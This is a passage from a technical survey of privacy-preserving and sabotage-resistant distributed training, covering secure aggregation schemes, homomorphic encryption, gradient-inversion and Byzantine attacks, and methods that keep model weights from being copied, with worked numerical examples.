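For large models, almost all the extra traffic comes from the wider entries. Key exchange also adds little traffic when the group is small. *SecFD-FL*, a 2026 system that forecasts demand for charging electric cars, has five clients, and its key exchange takes only 640 bytes for the whole run.

Computation is a bigger problem. Each worker must generate a full-length mask for every other worker, and the server must regenerate the masks of any that drop out. Hosseini, Chen and Khisti (2025), in *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption*, timed several protocols with up to 200 clients, a quarter of which dropped out. The method of Bonawitz and colleagues was faster than theirs with few clients, but its running time rose steeply as the number grew. A later version, SecAgg+, reduces the work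 by having each worker share masks with only a small random set of others.

Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026), in *DisAgg*, drop the masks and use shares for the addition itself. They rely on the fact that adding shares also adds the secrets. In this simplified example, each worker draws a line through its value and gives one point to each of two helpers:

| Worker | Value | Share for helper A | Share for helper B |
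|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 22 | 30 |

The server receives only 22 from A and 30 from B. The total falls by 8 from B to A, so one step further back it is 14. In the real protocol, the helpers are randomly chosen clients, and each share packs many gradient entries together. The server learns only the sum unless too many helpers collude with it.

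With 100,000 clients on 5G connections and updates of 100,000 entries, DisAgg was 4.6 times as fast as OPA, the best earlier protocol. But Mehmood and colleagues calculated that, with a million clients and a million weights, each DisAgg helper would have to download more than 12 GB per round in the fastest arrangement, compared with 32 MB under OPA. Using more helpers would reduce this to about 269 MB while keeping DisAgg at least three times as fast as OPA. The method suits small models on many phones. With 70 billion weights, a helper would have to download about 11 TB per round, even at the ratio of clients to packed entries that Mehmood and colleagues call a reasonable compromise.

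### Switches that add gradients

Sapio and colleagues built SwitchML to add gradients in a network switch. Each worker splits its gradient into packets, and all workers send their packets in the same order. The switch adds matching packets in a small slot of memory, sends the total to every worker once all have contributed, and then reuses the slot. At 100 gigabits per second, the slots took up only 1 MB, although the largest gradient in the tests was 2.3 GB.

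On 16 workers, SwitchML trained four communication-heavy models 1.13 to 2.27 times as fast as NVIDIA's library did over RDMA, which moves data directly between machines' memories. The headline speedup of 5.5 is relative to NVIDIA's library over ordinary TCP connections, which are slower.

Ordinary encryption would prevent the switch from adding up gradients, as it does in Blackwell's protected mode. Sapio and colleagues suggested that, given the gain in speed, "one might simply forego encryption for ML training traffic". That may be reasonable if the owner intends to publish the model and outsiders cannot reach the network. It is a poor choice for a secret model, because the switch then holds every finished gradient in readable form, and an attacker who knows the starting weights can use those gradients to copy the model.

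They also considered letting switches decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, but thought this would probably add high overhead. They left another idea, an encryption scheme that allows addition of encrypted values, for later work.

### How HEAR lets a switch add masked numbers

*HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) applies that idea with masks instead of heavier encryption. Suppose the three workers with values of 5, 7 and 2 use random masks of 200, 100 and 30. They send 205, 107 and 32, and the switch adds these to get 344, which wraps round at 256 to give 88. The masks add up to 330, which wraps round to 74. Each worker subtracts 74 from 88 and gets 14.

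With a thousand workers, each would have to generate a thousand pads to know their sum. HEAR avoids this by having every worker except the last also subtract the next worker's pad:

- Worker 1 sends 5 + 200 − 100 = 105.
- Worker 2 sends 7 + 100 − 30 = 77.
- Worker 3 sends 2 + 30 = 32.

The total is 214, and subtracting worker 1's pad of 200 leaves 14. Each worker generates at most two pads to send its gradient and one to read the result, however many workers there are. Workers generate the pads from secret keys and change them with every exchange. Otherwise, an observer could subtract one masked gradient from the next and see how the real gradient had changed.

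Chrapek and colleagues measured speeds of up to 9 GB per second for masking and 18 GB per second for unmasking on one processor core. At those speeds, masking and unmasking a gradient of 70 billion 32-bit entries would take one core about 47 seconds. Generating a separate mask for each of 999 other workers would take it more than four hours.

On a supercomputer with a 100-gigabit network, HEAR reached around 80% of the throughput of the machine's normal all-reduce software, on up to 32 servers. In simulated training, it lengthened each step by 31% for ResNet-152, an image model whose only communication is all-reduce. Three other models, including GPT-3, slowed by 3% to 17.5%. The tests used a slower network than those in current AI clusters and created the masks on CPUs, so the slowdown on modern GPUs could differ.

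HEAR needs no new hardware for whole numbers. Its method for adding floating-point numbers is less secure and would require changes to the switch's arithmetic. The method multiplies every worker's value for a given weight by the same secret factor, because otherwise the values could not be added. Gradients of 5 and 7 with a factor of 3 become 15 and 21, so someone on the network can still see their 5-to-7 ratio. Converting the gradients to whole numbers, as SwitchML does, would be safer.

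HEAR also assumes that only the network is untrustworthy, so each worker must run in a TEE or on a machine that the user trusts. In the example, worker 2 knows worker 3's pad of 30, so if it could tap worker 3's cable, it could calculate worker 3's gradient as 32 − 30 = 2. HEAR is therefore unsuitable for hospitals that do not want to reveal their gradients to each other, but this weakness hardly matters in a company's own cluster.

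The masks hide the gradients but don't protect the total from tampering. A malicious switch could add 50 to the masked total of 88, and every worker would end up with 64 instead of 14 without noticing. Chrapek and colleagues describe tags that can be summed along with the data so that workers can check the total. The tags could increase the amount of data by more than 200%, and the researchers know of no version for floating-point numbers. The tags also would not catch a dishonest worker, because it can submit any gradient under a valid mask.

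### Encryption that allows addition

Homomorphic encryption lets an aggregator add up data without decrypting it. In the simplest arrangement, all clients share one secret key. The aggregator adds the encrypted gradients, and the clients decrypt the total. But if any client gives the aggregator the key, the aggregator can read every client's gradients.

Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa (2026), in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, give each client its own key. Their scheme uses long lists of numbers, but single numbers show the idea. A client with key s encrypts its value m as

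b = −a·s + e + Δ·m

where a is a public random number, e is a small random error and Δ is a large scaling factor. Let a be 123 and Δ be 100, with arithmetic modulo 10,000. A client with the value 5, key 20 and error 3 sends 8,043. A second client with the value 7, key 31 and error −2 sends 6,885. The sum wraps round to 4,928. Adding a times the sum of the keys, 123 × 51 = 6,273, gives 11,201, which wraps round to 1,201. Rounding to the nearest hundred gives 12, the sum of 5 and 7.

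To decrypt the total, each client has to contribute its part of 6,273 without revealing its key, so it adds noise to that part. Its encryption key also includes a random pad, so its contribution cannot unlock its own gradient. The pads of all clients cancel when added together.

The leftover error of 1 in 1,201 is also dangerous, because attackers who learn such errors can work out the keys. Earlier schemes hid it under enormous amounts of noise, which required much larger numbers. In the scheme by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, each client instead stores the error it used, subtracts it during decryption and adds a small new one.

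The next table compares sizes and times. The sizes follow from the parameters in each work, and the time for HEAR is estimated from its masking speed. The other times were measured on one processor core with 32 clients and include one client's encryption and decryption plus the aggregator's work.

| Method | Bits per encrypted entry | Extra bits to decrypt | Time for 16.4 million entries |
|---|---|---|---|
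| No protection | 16 | 0 | None |
| HEAR, whole numbers | 32 | 0 | About 0.01 seconds |
| New homomorphic scheme | 42 | 42 | 6.1 seconds |
| Earlier scheme with several keys | 240 | 120 | 37.7 seconds |

For a model with 70 billion weights, each client would send 735 GB per exchange under the new scheme, compared with 140 GB without protection. The computation would take about seven hours on one core, or seven minutes if the work divided perfectly among 64 cores. That is too slow for a cluster that exchanges gradients every few seconds, but it could be acceptable for a few hospitals that exchange updates once a day.

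In return, the scheme needs much less trust than HEAR. Even if the aggregator colludes with all but one client, they learn only what the total reveals about the remaining client. The aggregator doesn't learn the total unless the clients choose to decrypt it for the aggregator. But the security proof assumes that everyone follows the protocol, and decryption needs every client to take part. Hosseini and colleagues use secret sharing to let a chosen number of clients decrypt the total when others are absent.

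### Encrypting only the most revealing entries

Encrypting only part of each gradient would reduce this overhead. Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared ways to choose which entries to encrypt in *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*. They attacked gradients from single training examples and recorded the smallest share of entries they had to encrypt to prevent a good reconstruction. "Failed" means that even the largest share they tried was not enough.

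| Attack and model | Largest gradient entries | Entries most sensitive to the input | Entries with the largest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image attack, two small networks | 20% | 30% | Failed |
| LAMP text attack, BERT | 40% | Failed | Failed |
| LAMP text attack, GPT-2 | 10% | 60% or failed | Failed |
| DAGER text attack, GPT-2 | 1% | 0.2–0.5% | 0.2% |

Choosing the largest gradient entries to encrypt worked best overall and needed no extra computation. Measuring sensitivity took about 45 minutes for a single GPT-2 example, even with a shortcut. The LAMP attack still recovered most of the words when all the attention layers, which contain 23% of the entries, were encrypted.

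The share of entries that needs encrypting depends heavily on the attack, which the defender cannot know in advance. Encrypting the 0.2% of entries with the largest weights stopped DAGER but did almost nothing against LAMP. The tests used only 5 to 10 examples per dataset and did not include newer text attacks such as TIGER, so a share that looks safe now may be too small against a newer attack.

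These tests also don't measure model confidentiality, because Gu and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the weights. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model and always encrypts the same 10% of gradient entries. An eavesdropper who records the averaged gradients can update the other 90% of the weights exactly and leave the rest at their public values. The resulting mixture of old and new weights might work nearly as well as the fine-tuned model.

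If the encrypted entries change at every step, the eavesdropper instead misses some of the updates to every weight. The missing entries are the largest ones. If the gradient's values follow a bell curve, the largest 10% by magnitude account for about 44% of its squared length. But AdamW limits how far a large gradient can move a weight, so the eavesdropper's copy of the model may be less inaccurate than that figure suggests. Anyone who wants to keep the weights secret should encrypt the whole gradient.

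### Why masks and compression clash

Sending only the largest entries of each gradient conflicts with masking, because the workers choose different entries. If worker 1 sends only its fourth entry and worker 2 only its ninth, the masks they share don't cancel. Sending masked zeros for all the other entries would fix the sum but save no bandwidth, since a masked zero is a random number that takes up as much space as any other.

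The positions of the chosen entries can also reveal private information. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that a keyboard model may have weights that receive a nonzero gradient only if the user typed a particular word. Someone who sees which entries a phone sent could then tell which of those words the user had recently typed, without reading the entries' values.

Masks also reduce the benefit of sending fewer bits per entry. A worker can send the sign of an unmasked entry as one bit, but a masked sign needs enough bits to hold the total across all workers. For 1,000 workers that is 10 bits, which is still smaller than a 16-bit entry.

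One repair, which also works for robust averaging, is for all the workers to send entries from the same random positions, though these are less informative than the largest entries. If the workers choose the positions from a shared seed, the masks cancel and nobody has to send the positions, so sending 1% of the entries cuts the traffic about 100-fold.

Hosseini and colleagues instead have each worker send a sketch, a short list of numbers in which each is a random combination of gradient entries. Suppose the combinations are

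first entry − second entry + fourth entry

second entry + third entry − fourth entry

A worker with the gradient (3, 0, 1, 0) sends the sketch (3, 1), and a worker with (0, 2, 0, 1) sends (−1, 1). The sketches add up to (2, 2), which is also the sketch of the summed gradient, (3, 2, 1, 1). The server can therefore add encrypted sketches, and the workers can estimate the full gradient from the decrypted total.

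The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. At 100-fold compression, its squared length can be about 101 times that of the true gradient. Each worker therefore keeps the part that the sketch lost and adds it to its next gradient. Hosseini and colleagues proved that training eventually converges at the same rate as without compression, but the extra error at the start grows with roughly the square of the compression ratio.

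Exchanging updates less often avoids the conflict. If each worker takes 30 steps alone and then sends one masked update, the masks still cancel, and both the masking overhead and the traffic fall 30-fold.

### How a dishonest server can isolate one worker

A server in federated learning can defeat secure aggregation without breaking its cryptography. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese described the attack in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2022). The server sends the normal model to its target and a doctored model to the other workers. In the doctored model, a layer of ReLU neurons outputs zero for every input, so the gradients for the weights feeding that layer are zero. When the server adds up the masked gradients, the masks cancel and the other workers contribute zero for these weights. If the target's gradient for one of them is 5, the sum is also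 5, so the server gets the target's gradient for that layer.

The workers can prevent this by checking that they all have the same model. For example, each worker can mix a short fingerprint of its model into the seeds for its masks, which adds almost no traffic. If two workers have different models, their masks don't match and the sum is meaningless. This doesn't help against attacks such as SEER, in which every worker can receive the same doctored model.

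The server could also fill the group with fake workers. If 99 of 100 participants are fake, it can subtract their known gradients from the sum to get the gradient of the only real one. Requiring many workers does not prevent this unless someone other than the server verifies who they are. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their design for phones, which cannot verify each other's identity. The server passes on the keys the phones use to set up their masks, so it could substitute its own. The researchers argue that this risk is tolerable because the code for that stage is small enough for outsiders to audit.

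Even a correctly computed sum of gradients can reveal training data. If eight workers each train on 16 examples, the server receives the equivalent of a gradient averaged over 128 examples, and Li and Li recovered meaningful text from averages of that size.

### Who receives the sum

Anyone who receives every sum can follow the model, and the designs differ in who that is.

| Design | Who receives the sum | Who can copy the model |
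|---|---|---|
| Pairwise masks or DisAgg | The server | The server and the workers |
| HEAR | The workers | The workers, but not the switch |
| Homomorphic encryption with several keys | The clients, and the aggregator if they allow it | The clients |
| Citadel | A TEE acting for the model's owner | The model's owner |

In ordinary data parallelism, workers need the current weights at every step, so they have the model even if only the server can decrypt the sum of the gradients. The server could withhold the result of the last step, but the workers would still have the model from one step earlier, which is almost identical.

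HEAR and homomorphic encryption protect the model from whoever adds up the gradients, as long as that party cannot obtain the weights another way. A company could therefore rent switches or servers to combine its gradients without revealing the model to the owner of that hardware. The machines that compute the gradients would still need separate protection.

Citadel, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues designed for companies that want to train on other organisations' data, protects those machines too. Each data owner's examples and a working copy of the model are inside a TEE, where the data owner cannot read the weights. Each TEE adds a mask to its gradient and sends the result to another TEE, which acts for the model's owner. The masks cancel when the gradients are summed, so the model's owner gets the trained model without seeing any single data owner's gradient. The masks matter less than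 the hardware for keeping the model confidential, because a data owner who breaks into its own TEE can take the model directly.

DeTA, a system for federated learning, uses TEEs for aggregation only. It splits each update among several protected aggregators and shuffles the entries, so someone who breaks into one aggregator gets only a scrambled fragment. This protects the participants' data from the aggregators, but it doesn't hide the model from the participants, who know how to reassemble the fragments and still train the full model.

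## Can hidden gradients still be checked for sabotage?

A server can check hidden gradients for sabotage, but checks with little overhead miss subtle attacks, and thorough ones add far too much overhead for a large language model. Workers can prove that their gradients are not too long without revealing them. This stops one worker from overriding the rest, though several attackers together can still push the model in the wrong direction. Computing a median or Krum on hidden gradients resists such attacks better but can require thousands of times as much traffic. Checking the combined gradients of small groups adds less overhead but reveals more about the gradients. If workers also add noise for differential privacy, sabotage becomes harder to detect because honest gradients vary more.

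### How masks protect a saboteur

Rules that resist sabotage compare individual gradients, which secure aggregation hides. In the previous section's example, three workers with the values 5, 7 and 2 sent the masked numbers 39, 93 and 138, which add up to 14 modulo 256. If worker 3 is malicious and uses 100 instead of 2, it sends 236 and the sum becomes 112. The server may suspect that something is wrong, but it can't tell which worker is responsible, because 236 is as plausible a masked number as 39 or 93.

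Recomputing the sum with one worker left out at a time would identify the saboteur, but it would also reveal the other workers' gradients. If the sum is 112 with worker 1 and 107 without it, worker 1's value must be 5.

### Proving that a hidden gradient is short

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The worker first sends a commitment, which hides a number but prevents the worker from changing it later. The worker then proves a statement about the hidden number.

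*Armadillo* (2025) describes a way to prove that a gradient's length is at most B. The worker subtracts the squared length from B² and writes the result as a sum of four squares, which is possible for a whole number exactly when it is zero or greater. If B is 6, a gradient of (3, 4) leaves 36 − 25 = 11, which is 3² + 1² + 1² + 0². A gradient of (6, 4) leaves 36 − 52 = −16, which is not a sum of squares.

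However, cryptographic arithmetic wraps round, so a worker could still cheat. Modulo 256, −16 is the same as 240, and 240 is 14² + 6² + 2² + 2². The worker must also prove that all the numbers are too small for the sum of their squares to wrap round. In this example, proving that none exceeds 6 would be enough, because six squares of at most 36 add up to no more than 216.

A worker could also prove that one gradient is short and then submit another. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) prevents this by tying the proof directly to the encrypted gradient that the server adds up. Its proofs can also show that the gradient's largest entry is within a limit, or that the gradient points in roughly the same direction as a public reference.

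*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has each client scale its gradient to a standard length, commit to every entry separately, and prove that the length is right apart from rounding. At a typical 32 bytes per commitment, the commitments for 70 billion weights would take 2.24 TB, or 16 times as much as the gradient itself.

### What a length limit leaves open

With 100 workers and a length limit of 1, one dishonest worker can move the average by at most 0.02. Without a limit, it could set the average to anything.

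Ten attackers working together can do much more. Honest gradients come from different examples and partly cancel, so their average might have a length of only 0.1 even if each has length 1. The 90 honest workers then contribute 90 × 0.1 = 9 in the right direction, while the ten attackers contribute 10 in the opposite direction. The update points backwards, although every gradient passed the length check. A tighter limit wouldn't help, because honest workers would have to shorten their gradients too.

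The A Little Is Enough attack also easily passes a check on gradient length, because its gradients are about the same length as those from honest workers. Comparing gradients with a reference direction could expose a reversed one, but a trusted party has to supply the reference.

### Finding a median by counting votes

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants can compute a median without a server and without showing each other their gradients. Sorting hidden numbers is resource-intensive, so each participant instead answers a yes-or-no question about how its own value compares with a public number, and the group counts the answers.

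Suppose four participants have the values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for one weight, an attacker has −50, and the search for the median covers −4 to 4. If at least three of the five answer that their value is at or below the number being tested, so is the median.

| Is your value at most… | Yes answers | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

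Ten questions narrow the range to a width of less than 0.01, close to the true median of 1.0. The attacker gets one vote per question, so submitting −50 does no more harm than submitting −5.

Before training, Giskard randomly assigns participants to small committees arranged in a tree. It then answers each question as follows, for all weights in parallel:

1. Each participant splits its answer, 1 for yes or 0 for no, into secret shares and sends one to each member of a committee.
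2. The committee checks that the hidden answer x is valid by computing x·(1 − x) from the shares. The result is zero only if x is 0 or 1. An attacker who submits 100 gets −9,900, and the committee replaces its answer with 0.
3. The committee adds up the shares and passes the hidden total up the tree in newly made shares.
4. The top committee adds random noise, reveals the noisy count, and sends the next question down.

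Participants therefore learn only noisy counts and the final median. The security proof requires that fewer than a quarter of participants be malicious.

### What Giskard costs

Giskard generates enormous traffic even for one weight. Touat and colleagues calculated that, if 10% of participants are malicious, ten questions about one number put a load on the busiest participant of 392 GB with 1,000 participants and 1.99 TB with a million. At their assumed connection speed of 1 gigabit per second, the transfers would take 52 minutes and 4.4 hours, in line with their modelled times of minutes to hours. If the load grows in proportion to the number of weights, as their formulas imply, each exchange for a model with 100,000 weights would take about ten years with 1,000 participants.

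The tree spreads the work better than earlier designs. With a million participants, 1% of them malicious, a single committee doing everything would burden its members 722 times as heavily as the tree does. But larger shares of attackers require larger committees. The busiest of a million participants would transfer 146 GB if 5% were malicious and 3.09 petabytes if 20% were. When 10% of participants are malicious, generating the noise accounts for about 90% of the load. Leaving out the noise would avoid that work, but the participants would lose differential privacy.

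Touat and colleagues tested accuracy separately, on unencrypted gradients from 100 participants. They made 25 of the participants malicious, slightly more than the security proof allows, and let these attackers see every honest gradient. The table compares Giskard's median with CAF, a more complex rule that gives less weight to gradients that stand out in the directions of greatest variation.

| Images and how participants' data compare | Giskard, inner-product manipulation | Giskard, A Little Is Enough | CAF, inner-product manipulation | CAF, A Little Is Enough |
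|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, similar | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Handwritten digits, very different | 18% | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, similar | 57% | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, very different | 11% | 19% | 29% | 63% |

Giskard is based on the median, so it also handles varied data poorly. CAF handles such data much better, but Touat and colleagues consider it too demanding to compute on secret shares.

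### Showing servers disguised distances

*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) uses two or more servers and a form of homomorphic encryption that the servers can undo only if all of them cooperate. The servers jointly create a secret factor r that none of them knows. Clients multiply their encrypted gradients by r, and the servers calculate the squared differences between every pair of gradients. They decrypt only these squared differences, each multiplied by r², and run Krum on the decrypted values.

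Suppose three clients have the values 1.0, 1.1 and −50, and r is 7. The squared differences between them are 0.01, 2,601 and 2,611.21. The servers see these multiplied by r², which gives 0.49, 127,449 and about 127,949. These numbers show that the third client's value is far from the other two without revealing the value itself.

Because r is the same for every weight, the servers learn the relative sizes of all the differences between clients, entry by entry. Kasyap and colleagues argue that the disguised values look random, but the values can't look random as a group if the servers can rank them. The published commitments are a bigger weakness. Each client publishes a known number g raised to the power of each gradient entry, so that others can check the servers' arithmetic. Recovering the exponent is hard when it is a large random number, but an entry rounded to 16 bits has only 65,536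 possible values, and anyone can try them all. The commitments in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* prevent this by mixing in a random number. PRoVeFL's results are therefore better evidence of how much overhead such checks add than of how well they protect data.

The next table shows the traffic in gigabytes for two servers and a model with 100,000 weights. The third column is for FLTrust, a rule that compares each gradient with one that the servers compute on trusted data.

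| Clients | Length check | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.132 | 0.824 | 3.220 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.263 | 2.257 | 13.030 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.527 | 5.924 | 26.180 |

With 200 clients, Krum needs more than 5,000 times as much traffic as the length check. Krum may need even more, because its figure only doubles from 100 to 200 clients, while the number of pairs quadruples. But the length check's figure seems to leave out the clients' uploads. In a similar test that limited the largest entry, each client sent about 10 MB, compared with 0.2 MB for an unencrypted 16-bit gradient.

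Even simple checks can be slow. In RoFL, an earlier system, clients prove that their updates are within bounds. Kasyap and colleagues report that RoFL took 4,742 seconds for a model with 818,000 weights, while PRoVeFL took about one second.

### The gap to language models

The largest model in PRoVeFL's tests had 818,000 weights, and a model with 70 billion is about 86,000 times as large. The table below scales the results for 200 clients and 100,000 weights in proportion to model size. The times assume a link of 50 GB per second.

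| Weights | Length check | Krum |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (reported) | 0.005 GB | 26 GB |
| 100 million, such as an adapter | 5 GB, 0.1 seconds | 26 TB, 9 minutes |
| 70 billion | 3.5 TB, 70 seconds | 18 petabytes, 4 days |

The length check's figures are probably too high, because its traffic per weight fell in tests with larger models. The check would still be too slow for a cluster that exchanges gradients every few seconds, but it might suit a run that exchanges updates every 20 minutes over fast links. Krum on hidden gradients is impractical for a full language model. A few hospitals that train a small adapter and exchange updates once a day could use either method. Giskard would need 27 billion terabytes per exchange for 70 billion weights, even with 1,000 participants.

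### Checking groups of three

*SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids heavy cryptography during aggregation by showing the server only the sum of three clients' gradients. Suppose clients A, B and C have the values 5, 7 and 2, and have agreed with the server on offsets of 10, 20 and 30.

1. A splits its 5 into 60 and −55. It sends 60 to C, and −55 plus its offset, which makes −45, to B.
2. B adds its value and offset and sends −45 + 7 + 20 = −18 to C.
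3. C adds everything up, including its own value and offset, and sends 60 − 18 + 2 + 30 = 74 to the server.
4. The server subtracts the three offsets and gets 14.

The server then measures how the group's gradient changes the model's accuracy. All three clients lose a point if accuracy falls by more than a set amount, and gain one if it rises by more than that amount. The groups change every round, so a malicious client should keep losing points while its honest partners recover. With 25% of clients malicious, an honest client shares its group with at least one of them in about 44% of rounds, so a single lost point is weak evidence that a client is malicious. Once a client's score falls too low, the server excludes it. The other clients then help decrypt the excluded client's stored gradients so that the server can remove their effect from the model.

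In tests with 150 clients, SMTFL detected over 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged at most 5% of the honest ones. When 45% of clients sent random updates, accuracy on pictures of clothing was 87.5% with SMTFL and 10% without it. But the attacks were crude, and the malicious clients attacked in every round. Zhao and colleagues did not test the attack A Little Is Enough, which might never lower accuracy enough in one round for a client to lose a point.

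SMTFL also requires considerable trust, although its title refers to "untrusted participants". The server may be curious but must follow the protocol. Two clients in a group can expose the third's gradients if the server helps them. Zhao and colleagues argue that self-interested clients won't do this because they would risk exposing their own gradients. That risk doesn't deter one party that controls both clients, as in a Sybil attack.

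Even without collusion, a sum of three gradients may reveal training data. In the tests, image reconstruction failed against the group sums, but the clients trained for at least 20 local epochs on batches of 100. Three clients with small batches of text would be much more exposed.

### How privacy noise hides sabotage

Workers who don't trust the server can add differential-privacy noise to their gradients before sending them. This spreads out the honest gradients, which makes malicious ones harder to detect. In the earlier example of A Little Is Enough, two attackers among ten workers lowered the average from 0.2 to 0.14 while staying within one standard deviation (0.3) of the honest average. If each honest worker adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.2, the total standard deviation rises to about 1.24. The attackers can then send −1.04 and still be within one standard deviation. The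 average becomes −0.05, so the weight moves in the wrong direction.

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, worked out how this depends on model size. Like Krum's proof, the standard proofs for other robust rules need the true gradient to be long compared with the spread of honest ones, and the length of the privacy noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, d. For a rule called MDA, which averages the n − b gradients that lie closest together, the proof can hold only if the share of bad workers is at most

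C·M / (8·√d + C·M), where C = ε / √(ln(1.25/δ))

Here M is the number of examples each worker uses per step, and ε and δ set the privacy guarantee for that step. Guerraoui and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50, with 25.6 million weights, would need batches of more than 5,000 per worker. The full formula is stricter: with ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, batches of 5,000 allow only about 3% bad workers, and tolerating 10% takes nearly 17,000 examples per worker. A model with 70 billion weights would need about 880,000 examples per worker to tolerate the same 10%.

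They also trained a model with only 69 weights on 11 workers, five of them malicious. With batches of 50, training worked with either noise or attacks, but the two together noticeably harmed it. With batches of 500, training worked even with both. They therefore describe the conflict as an antagonism, not a strict impossibility. The proofs also use a condition that is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a rule might still work when the condition fails.

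Later work found a less severe conflict. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that the error must be at least roughly

d/(ε²·n·N²) + (b/n)/(ε²·N²) + (b/n)·ζ²

where b of the n workers are bad, each has N examples, and ζ² again stands for the differences between honest workers' data. The first term is the cost of privacy alone, the last is the cost of robustness alone, and the middle one is the extra cost of combining them. The middle term is only b/d times the first, so it is negligible for a large model. The cost of privacy alone still grows with the number of weights.

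Allouah and colleagues found a rule, SMEA, that nearly achieves this limit for certain well-behaved loss functions. But SMEA searches every possible set of honest workers, and with 100 workers and ten attackers there are about 17 trillion such sets. The known guarantee for the median has an extra factor of d in the middle term. With ten attackers, this makes that term ten times as large as the error caused by privacy alone.

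The conflict comes largely from workers adding noise before the server compares their gradients. Allouah and colleagues cite work showing that privacy and robustness can even help each other when a trusted server adds the noise. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) nearly matches the accuracy of a trusted server by having workers coordinate their noise with shared randomness. But the randomness has to stay secret. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) points out that malicious participants who learn honest workers' random seeds can subtract the noise exactly.

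Giskard avoids scattering the gradients by adding noise only to the vote counts. Touat and colleagues compared this with adding noise to each gradient, using 11,850 simulated participants, 24% of them malicious. Under inner-product manipulation at ε = 100, Giskard reached 63.1% accuracy, compared with 16.0% for CAF and 10% for an ordinary median. But ε = 100 guarantees practically no privacy, and stronger privacy needs much more noise. By their formula, reaching an ε of about 8 for a single exchange of a model with 100,000 weights requires noise with a standard deviation of about 700 votes on every count, which would obscure the result of a vote among 1,000 participants.

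## Can strangers train a model that none of them can copy?

Strangers can train a model together without any of them holding all of it, but nobody has shown that this keeps a large model from being copied. If each machine holds only some of the layers, an attacker can leave and rejoin until it has collected every part. A method from 2025 scrambles the parts so that pieces collected at different times don't fit together. It adds less than 2% to training time, but its inventors tested it only on models of about a billion weights, in simulations on single machines. It also seems to have weaknesses that they did not test. A 40-day public run in 2026 relied instead on its organiser, which could have assembled the whole model itself.

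### Collecting the parts one at a time

In data parallelism, every participant holds the full weights and can copy them. Pipeline parallelism gives each machine only one stage, a group of consecutive layers.

An attacker can still collect the stages one by one by joining, saving the weights of its stage, leaving, and rejoining under another name in the hope of getting a different stage. With eight equally likely stages, a single machine would need about 22 visits on average to see them all, and an attacker with several machines would need fewer. The weights change slowly late in a run, so pieces collected a few hours apart then would probably still work together.

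Preventing copying matters most to projects that want to pay their contributors, because participants who can copy the finished model can use it or sell access to it without sharing the income. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025) try to prevent copying while leaving the code and training data public.

### Transforms that cancel between neighbours

At regular intervals, their method changes the form in which neighbouring stages exchange activations. Each time, a stage draws a random invertible transform, which is a matrix whose effect another matrix, its inverse, can undo. The stage multiplies its last weight matrix by the transform and sends the transform to the next stage, which multiplies its own first matrix by the inverse. Both stages then delete the transform. The two changes cancel, so the model's output stays the same.

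Suppose stage 1 sends the numbers (3, 1). Stage 2 multiplies the first number by the row (1, 0) and the second by the row (2, 1), then adds the results to get (5, 1). One transform turns any pair (a, b) into (−b, a), and a later one swaps the two numbers.

| Weights in use | Stage 1 sends | Stage 2's rows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages at the start | (3, 1) | (1, 0) and (2, 1) | (5, 1) |
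| Both after one transform | (−1, 3) | (−2, −1) and (1, 0) | (5, 1) |
| Both after two transforms | (3, −1) | (1, 0) and (−2, −1) | (5, 1) |
| Stage 1 at the start, stage 2 after two | (3, 1) | (1, 0) and (−2, −1) | (1, −1) |

The last row shows what an attacker gets by combining pieces from different times. To repair the mismatch, the attacker needs the combination of the two transforms, which in this example flips the sign of the second number. In Llama 3.2 1B, an open model used in the tests, each token's activations are 2,048 numbers, so the combined transform is a matrix with about 4.2 million entries.

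Participants know the transforms they apply, so they could connect pieces from consecutive intervals. Newcomers therefore have to wait two intervals before joining.

Transformers get extra protection from their skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Without them, an attacker could match each pair of neighbouring stages separately. Skip connections link the transforms on both sides of a stage, so each stage has to match both of its neighbours at once, and the attacker needs all the stages from within three consecutive intervals.

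### What the transforms cost

With a transform every 100 steps, training took 1.6% longer and used less than 1% more memory. Long and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on 1.9 billion tokens, and the final loss differed by at most 0.01 from ordinary training. The transforms in these runs were rotations and reflections, which don't stretch the activations. Transforms that also stretched or shrank the activations by up to about 10% raised the largest model's loss from 3.16 to 4.48.

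The overhead is higher when the finished model is in use. A transform every 30 seconds added about 3% to response times and 10% to GPU memory use. Rounding errors also build up, because no further training corrects them. After 10,000 transforms, models in 32-bit arithmetic had barely changed, but 16-bit models became unusable unless the system kept a high-precision copy of the weights.

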